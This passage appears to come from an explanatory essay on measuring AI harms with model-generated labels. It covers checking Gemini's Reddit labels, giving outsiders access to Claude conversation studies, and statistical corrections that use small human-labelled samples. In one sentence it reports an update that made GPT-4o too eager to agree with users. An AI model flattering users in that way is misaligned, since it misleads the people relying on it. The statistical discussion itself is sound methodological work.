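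The posts concern many companies' products, so only some of Gemini's judgments are about Google's. But if Gemini treated complaints about Google more leniently, the results would make Google's products look better than they are. The researchers had people check Gemini's output, but they don't report separate error rates for posts about Google and posts about its competitors.

To test the first stage, two researchers read 50 posts that Gemini had marked as describing AI harm and 50 that it had not. In this sample, 70 percent of the marked posts were correct, and Gemini had found 97 percent of the true cases. The 97 percent figure doesn't apply to the full collection, because Gemini left about nine in ten posts unmarked there, compared with half in the sample. The sample results imply that Gemini missed one case among the 50 unmarked posts, or 2 percent. At that rate, it would have missed about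 104,000 cases among the 5.2 million unmarked posts, compared with about 402,000 it marked correctly, and would have found about 80 percent of all cases. Because this estimate depends on a single missed post, the real figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 43 to 96 percent.

Some of the trends are more credible because they match events with known dates. Posts grieving the loss of an AI companion rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model permanently. A constant error rate could not easily produce increases in those particular months. The same version of Gemini labelled posts from the whole period, so a model update can't explain the increases either.

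Rowe and colleagues describe their system as a "scouting tool" for finding problems that deserve closer study. They caution that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and that Gemini's own biases may have shaped the categories. They suggest repeating the analysis with different models to see which results depend on Gemini. This would be affordable, since computing for the whole project cost about $3,500. They plan to release only summaries of the posts, to protect privacy. Outsiders could relabel those summaries, but they would need to collect the original posts again to detect errors Gemini made when it wrote them.

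### What outside access would allow

A company's internal checks can miss a problem even when the company has good reason to look for one. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* discusses an update that made GPT-4o too eager to agree with users. Before the release, the company's tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good, and the few users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

Outsiders can already partly check the Claude study, because Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions. Researchers could apply them to WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and compare Opus's ratings with those of human readers and other companies' models. But Opus's error rates might be different for conversations with Claude. When Anthropic ran Clio on WildChat, it found many requests for image-generation prompts, a much less prominent use of Claude.

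People with access to the original conversations could test the flags more directly. If they read a random 200 of the 1,140 conversations flagged as severe for distorted beliefs and confirmed half of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of correct flags would run from about 43 to 57 percent. That estimate would be fairly precise and require far less reading than the 3,000 checks needed to rule out a false-positive rate above 0.1 percent.

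Finding missed cases would be much harder. Haiku filtered out about 1.39 million conversations. If people read 3,000 of these and found no severe case, the rest could still contain nearly 1,400, more than Opus flagged in total. Outsiders could search more efficiently by having another company's model rate the discarded conversations and then reading those it marked as severe. They would also need to read some that neither model marked, to look for shared errors.

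Outside researchers could do this without the company publishing anyone's conversations. Anthropic already allows a few authorized safety staff to read flagged conversations in a secure environment, and it could give independent researchers similar access with users' permission. For the automated part, a company could run an open-weights model on its own computers and give outsiders only the totals, so no conversation would leave its systems. The outsiders would still need to verify how the company drew the sample and which model it ran.

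Researchers could also compare Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini using the same rating instructions and sampling method, but they would still see only what people told the chatbots. To find out whether users later regretted a decision or kept a false belief, researchers would have to ask them, which is why Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews and randomized trials.

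## Can a small human-labelled sample correct the result?

A few hundred human labels can do more than show how often a model is wrong. If researchers pick the texts at random, they can use the same labels to correct the model's result. They take the model's rate over all the texts and add the average gap between the human labels and the model's labels in the validation sample:

corrected rate = model's rate in all texts + (human rate in the sample − model's rate in the sample)

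The correction works however biased the model is. If researchers could draw the random sample many times, the model's rate in the sample would average out to its rate in all the texts. The two model rates therefore cancel out on average and leave the human rate. For example, if a model marks nothing as toxic, both of its rates are zero and the corrected rate is just the human rate in the sample, so the model neither improves the estimate nor biases it.

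Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) applied it to machine-learning predictions and extended the idea to medians, other percentiles and regressions.

### Correcting the toxicity example

In the toxicity example, true toxicity stayed at 10 percent, but the model's estimate fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent once people began writing with AI. Suppose the later period has 100,000 posts and people label a random 500 of them. In a typical sample, the model misses 14 or 15 toxic posts and marks 9 harmless ones as toxic, so the toxicity rate from the human labels is 1.1 points higher than the model's. Adding 1.1 to 8.9 gives the correct 10.0 percent.

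A real sample would rarely give exactly 1.1. The standard error measures how much the corrected rate would typically vary from one sample to another:

standard error = √(variance of the gap / number of human labels + variance of the model's labels / number of model labels)

For each post, the gap is 1 if the model missed a toxic post, −1 if it marked a harmless post as toxic, and 0 if the two labels match. The labels differ on only 4.7 percent of posts, so the variance of the gap is about 0.047, and with 500 human labels the standard error is about 1.0 percentage point. The human labels alone have a variance of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, which gives a standard error of 1.3 points. Combined with the model's labels, 500 human labels are about as precise as 960 human labels alone.

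The earlier period needs its own correction of 0.2 points. If people label 500 posts from that period too, the typical estimate of the change is zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 2.6 points to a rise of 2.6. Without correction, the interval would run from a fall of 1.2 points to a fall of 0.6, and the researchers would report a fall that did not happen.

The correction removes the false fall, but the study can no longer detect a real change of that size. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true fall from 10 to 9.1 percent, researchers would need about 8,000 human labels in each period, however many posts the model labelled. At one minute per post, one coder would need about 267 hours to label both periods, compared with 17 hours for 500 posts per period.

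If the model were better, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.995 in the later period, the standard error would fall to about 0.4 points, and 500 human labels would give as much precision as about 4,700 used without the model. But the sample would then contain only about five errors, too few for the usual formula to be reliable. If it contained none, the formula would imply that the model was perfect. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give intervals that don't depend on large samples.

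### How the methods differ

Several methods build on this formula. Dell and Rambachan (2026) compare them in *Measurement with Validation Samples*, a lecture for economists, and show that the basic versions are the same calculation written in different ways.

One difference is how much the method trusts the model. With a poor model, the basic correction can be less precise than the human labels alone. Suppose the model catches only half of the toxic posts and wrongly marks a tenth of the harmless ones. With 500 human labels, the corrected rate has a standard error of 1.7 points, compared with 1.3 for the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem with an adjustable weight:

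corrected rate = human rate in the sample + weight × (model's rate in all texts − model's rate in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the basic correction, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. The method calculates the weight from the data. For this poor model, the best weight is about 0.3, which makes the result slightly more precise than the human labels alone.

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) describes *design-based supervised learning*, which allows some texts to have a higher chance of human labelling than others. In its simplest form, a post that no person has read keeps the model's label. For a post that a person has read, researchers subtract the model's label from the human label, divide the difference by the post's chance of selection, and add the result to the model's label. Suppose toxic posts are labelled 1 and others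 0, and people read 500 posts picked at random from 100,000. Each post's chance of selection is 0.005, so a toxic post that the model missed gets a value of 1 / 0.005 = 200. It stands for itself and 199 similar posts that nobody read. Researchers then run their usual analysis on these values. The full method first trains a second model to predict the human labels from the first model's labels and other facts about each text, which can make the result more precise.

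Egami and colleagues tested the method on 17 datasets with 100 human labels each, using flan-ul2, an older open model. On a toxicity task, the model was right only 57 percent of the time, and its uncorrected estimate of how common toxicity was was off by about 35 percentage points. The correction removed this bias, and its 95 percent intervals contained the right answer 95 percent of the time. But the corrected estimate's typical error was 4.9 points, hardly better than the 5.0 points from the human labels alone. On a misinformation task, where the model was right 78 percent of the time, the correction reduced the typical error from 5.0 to 4.3 points, about the same improvement as adding 35 human labels.

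Ludwig and colleagues apply the same correction to regressions. Researchers first run the regression with the model's labels. They then run it on the model's errors (the model's label minus the human one) in the validation sample, and subtract the second result from the first. In the toxicity example, the first regression shows a fall of 0.9 points. The model's rate is 0.2 points too low before and 1.1 points too low after, so the second regression also shows a fall of 0.9 points, and the corrected change is zero.

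Correcting with a human-labelled sample also makes it harder to get a desired result by switching models or prompts, because the corrected results all estimate what the human coders would have found. A researcher could still try many combinations and publish the most favourable result, but the results would differ only by chance.

### When the correction fails

The correction works only if researchers know each text's chance of being selected for people to read, and no text's chance is zero. Dell and Rambachan point out that social scientists often break this rule when a category is rare, by having people read only texts that contain certain keywords. If coders read only posts that contain swearing, they will never see the polite insults that the model misses, and the correction will leave those errors in place. Selecting only the posts the model is least sure about has the same flaw.

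Each group in a comparison also needs its own human labels. Suppose researchers combine the samples from both periods and calculate one average gap, 0.65 points. Adding it to both rates gives 10.45 percent before and 9.55 percent after. The false fall of 0.9 points remains, because adding the same number to both rates doesn't change the difference between them.

Labels from one period can't simply replace labels from another, a problem Dell and Rambachan (2026) examine in a companion lecture, *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*. Suppose people labelled only posts from before the change in writing. If researchers assumed that the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, they would estimate a later toxicity rate of 8.8 percent. If they instead assumed that marked and unmarked posts were each as likely to be truly toxic as before, they would estimate 9.3 percent. The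 true rate is 10 percent. Both assumptions fail because AI changed how people write, which is what the study set out to examine.

#### Coders who make the model's mistakes

The human labels can contain errors as long as they are right on average in each group. If coders wrongly mark as many posts toxic as they miss, the errors cancel out in the corrected rate. If they share the model's bias, the correction removes only part of it. Suppose the coders recognize all the toxic posts that people wrote unaided, but only 80 percent of the toxic AI-assisted ones. The corrected rate for the later period will then centre on 9.4 percent, and the study will show a false fall of 0.6 percentage points. Adding more human labels would narrow the margin of error around that figure without removing the bias.

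Coders who rely on AI can do more damage. If they accept all of the model's labels, the gap between their labels and the model's is always zero, so the corrected rate is still 8.9 percent. The variance of the gap is also zero, so the standard error shrinks to its minimum, about 0.1 points, even though the sample provides no independent check on the model.

Researchers who don't fully trust either people or models can try to infer each annotator's error rates from how often the annotators agree. Three annotators who each answer yes or no can produce eight patterns of answers. The frequencies of those patterns add up to 100 percent, so only seven of them are free to vary. The true prevalence and each annotator's sensitivity and specificity make seven unknowns. If all three annotators do better than chance and their errors are independent, researchers can solve for all seven.

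Language models don't meet the second requirement. Dell and Rambachan tested pairs of prompts given to the same model, using human labels as the standard. The labels departed from independence by 3 to 6 times the amount needed to reject it at the 5 percent level for the topics of congressional bills, and by 8 to 20 times that amount for the tone of immigration speeches. Errors were also strongly correlated between models. Mistakes in the human labels could account for some of this, but the evidence against independence is far too strong to assume it. It is safer to assume only that the correlation is no larger than some limit, and to report the range of answers this allows.

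Other methods need less human labelling but more assumptions. Christensen and Hansen (2026), in *Performing Valid Inference with AI/ML-Generated Covariates*, offer corrections for economists who lack extensive validation data, which they say is usual.

Researchers can't keep checking coders against other coders forever. In *Construct Validity*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) recommend including at least some well-accepted measures built by a different method. For toxicity, researchers could look at how often the targets of a post reported it to moderators. Such reports have their own biases, but these probably differ from the biases of a paid coder or a language model.

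#### When nobody knows who used AI

A before-and-after study can correct its toxicity rates without knowing which posts AI helped to write, because the date of each post is known. A study that compares AI-assisted posts with human ones also needs labels for which posts are AI-assisted, and if a detector assigns them, correcting the toxicity labels won't fix the detector's mistakes.

Suppose AI assists 30 percent of posts, and 10 percent of posts are toxic whether or not AI assisted them. The detector catches 80 percent of the AI-assisted posts. It also wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless human posts but only 2 percent of toxic ones, perhaps because it classes polite writing as AI-assisted more often. Even if every toxicity label were correct, 8.3 percent of the posts classed as AI-assisted would be toxic, compared with 10.7 percent of the rest, so AI-assisted posts would wrongly appear more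 civil.

Duan and Pelger (2026), in *Inference with AI-Generated Covariates*, correct regressions in which AI supplied the explanatory variable. When they studied how news sentiment relates to stock returns, their confidence interval was about half as long as the one from human labels alone. But while people can judge the sentiment of a news story, they often can't tell whether a short comment involved a chatbot. A validation sample for authorship would therefore need better evidence, such as records of what people typed or an experiment in which researchers decide who gets a chatbot.

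### Letting the model's doubts guide the coders

People's time is the main constraint, so it makes sense to have them read the posts that the model is most likely to get wrong. *Confidence-driven inference*, a method by Gligorić and colleagues, does this while still giving every text the required chance of selection. The model labels each text and reports its confidence. As people label texts, a second program learns which labels and confidence levels tend to go with mistakes. The method then picks more texts where errors are more likely, but makes a tenth of its selections at random. The final estimate accounts for each text's chance of selection and adjusts how much weight the model's labels get.

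Labelling a larger share of the posts the model was least sure about can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose four fifths of the model's errors in the later period are among the 10,000 least certain posts. If people label 200 of those and 300 of the other 90,000, the standard error is about 0.7 points, compared with about 1.0 for a purely random sample of 500. A random sample would need about 1,000 posts to match that. The estimate must be weighted, because each labelled post represents 50 posts in the uncertain group and 300 in the other. A plain average of the gaps between human and model labels would give a result of 12.6 percent instead of 10.

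Focusing the labelling on posts the model is unsure about helps less if the model is confidently wrong, for example if it is quite sure that a polite insult is harmless. If its errors were spread evenly over confident and unconfident answers, the same 500 labels would give a standard error of 1.1 points, slightly worse than a random sample. The estimate would still be right on average, because people also read some of the posts the model was sure about.

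### A test of 21 remedies

Baumann and colleagues' study of "LLM hacking" measured how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions and tested whether human labels could prevent this. They compared 21 remedies, which combined three ways of choosing texts for people to label with three ways of using the human labels: alone, mixed with a model's labels, or to correct a model's labels. For remedies that used a model, they also compared picking one at random, always using GPT-4o, and picking whichever did best on the human-labelled texts.

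Mixing in human labels without any correction helped little, and false-positive rates were still 30 to 38 percent. This is expected, because replacing the model's labels with human ones on 500 of the 100,000 toxicity posts would move the measured rate only from 8.900 to about 8.906 percent.

Using only 100 human labels did much better, with a false-positive rate of about 10 percent, though in theory it should be 5 percent. Some of the excess may come from comparisons whose p-values were just above 0.05 in the full set of human labels. Confidence-driven inference brought the rate down to 5 percent with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it substantially.

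However, corrected estimates missed real differences more often than the uncorrected mixtures did, by up to 60 percentage points. When Baumann and colleagues combined all the kinds of wrong conclusion into an overall risk, using 1,000 human labels and no model did best on average, with a risk of about 20 percent. How they chose the texts made little difference. Picking the best model for each task lowered the risk by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o. When people could label only very few texts, adding a strong model's labels reduced the overall risk.

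Baumann and colleagues suggest uncorrected mixtures for studies in which missing a real effect is the greater worry, such as replications. This advice would be risky for research on AI's effects, because researchers using an uncorrected mixture could report a change in the model's error rates as a finding.

### Why another test was more encouraging

Ludwig and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 congressional bills, had OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to small versions of GPT-5 label the topics, and used human labels for only 250 bills in each sample. They then estimated how a bill's topic relates to characteristics of its sponsor, such as party. In every combination of topic, sponsor characteristic, model and prompt, the corrected estimate had a lower mean squared error (the average squared distance from the right answer) than the estimate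 from the human labels alone. They describe the model's labels as a way to amplify a small human sample, not replace it. Results were similar with as few as 125 human labels.

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two teams used different baselines. Baumann's figure of 60 points comes from comparing corrected estimates with uncorrected mixtures, while Ludwig compares corrected estimates with human labels alone. The toxicity example shows how both results can hold. The table is based on 100,000 posts and 500 human labels in each period.

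| Method | Reports a change when nothing has changed | Misses a true fall from 10 to 8 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels, uncorrected | Almost always | Almost never |
| Human labels alone | 5% | 80% |
| Model labels, corrected | 5% | 65% |

The corrected estimate misses far more real falls than the uncorrected one, as Baumann found. But the uncorrected estimate's detections mean little, because it shows a fall whether or not there is one. The correction is better than using the human labels alone, as Ludwig found, and cuts the mean squared error roughly in half, but it misses the fall about two times in three. An estimate can become much more accurate without becoming statistically significant, and Baumann's study counted only significance.

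The sample sizes add to the difference. Baumann and colleagues judged every result against the full human labels, which covered up to about 10,000 texts per task, enough to make even small differences significant. No method can reliably find differences that small with 100 human labels and a mediocre model. With 50 human labels in each of two groups, and a category that covers about half of the texts, a difference must be about 28 percentage points to have an 80 percent chance of being significant.

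Baumann found that human labels alone did better on average than correction, whereas the table shows the opposite. The most likely reason is the quality of the models' labels. Sorting bills by topic is fairly clear-cut, but Baumann's 37 tasks included some on which the models' average F1 score was only about 0.2. On those tasks, the gap between human and model labels varies so much that correction can add more noise than it removes. An adjustable weight should prevent this, but it may be hard to set well from only 100 labels. Today's models are more accurate than the ones Baumann tested, which should favour correction, but no one has repeated the test of all 21 remedies with them.

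Researchers can check which result applies to their own study by comparing the variance of the gap with the variance of the human labels in a random validation sample. If the gap varies clearly less, the model's labels will make the estimate more precise. If it doesn't, they should report the estimate from the human labels alone or pay for more human labels. They should commit to this rule before they see either estimate, so that they can't choose the one they prefer.
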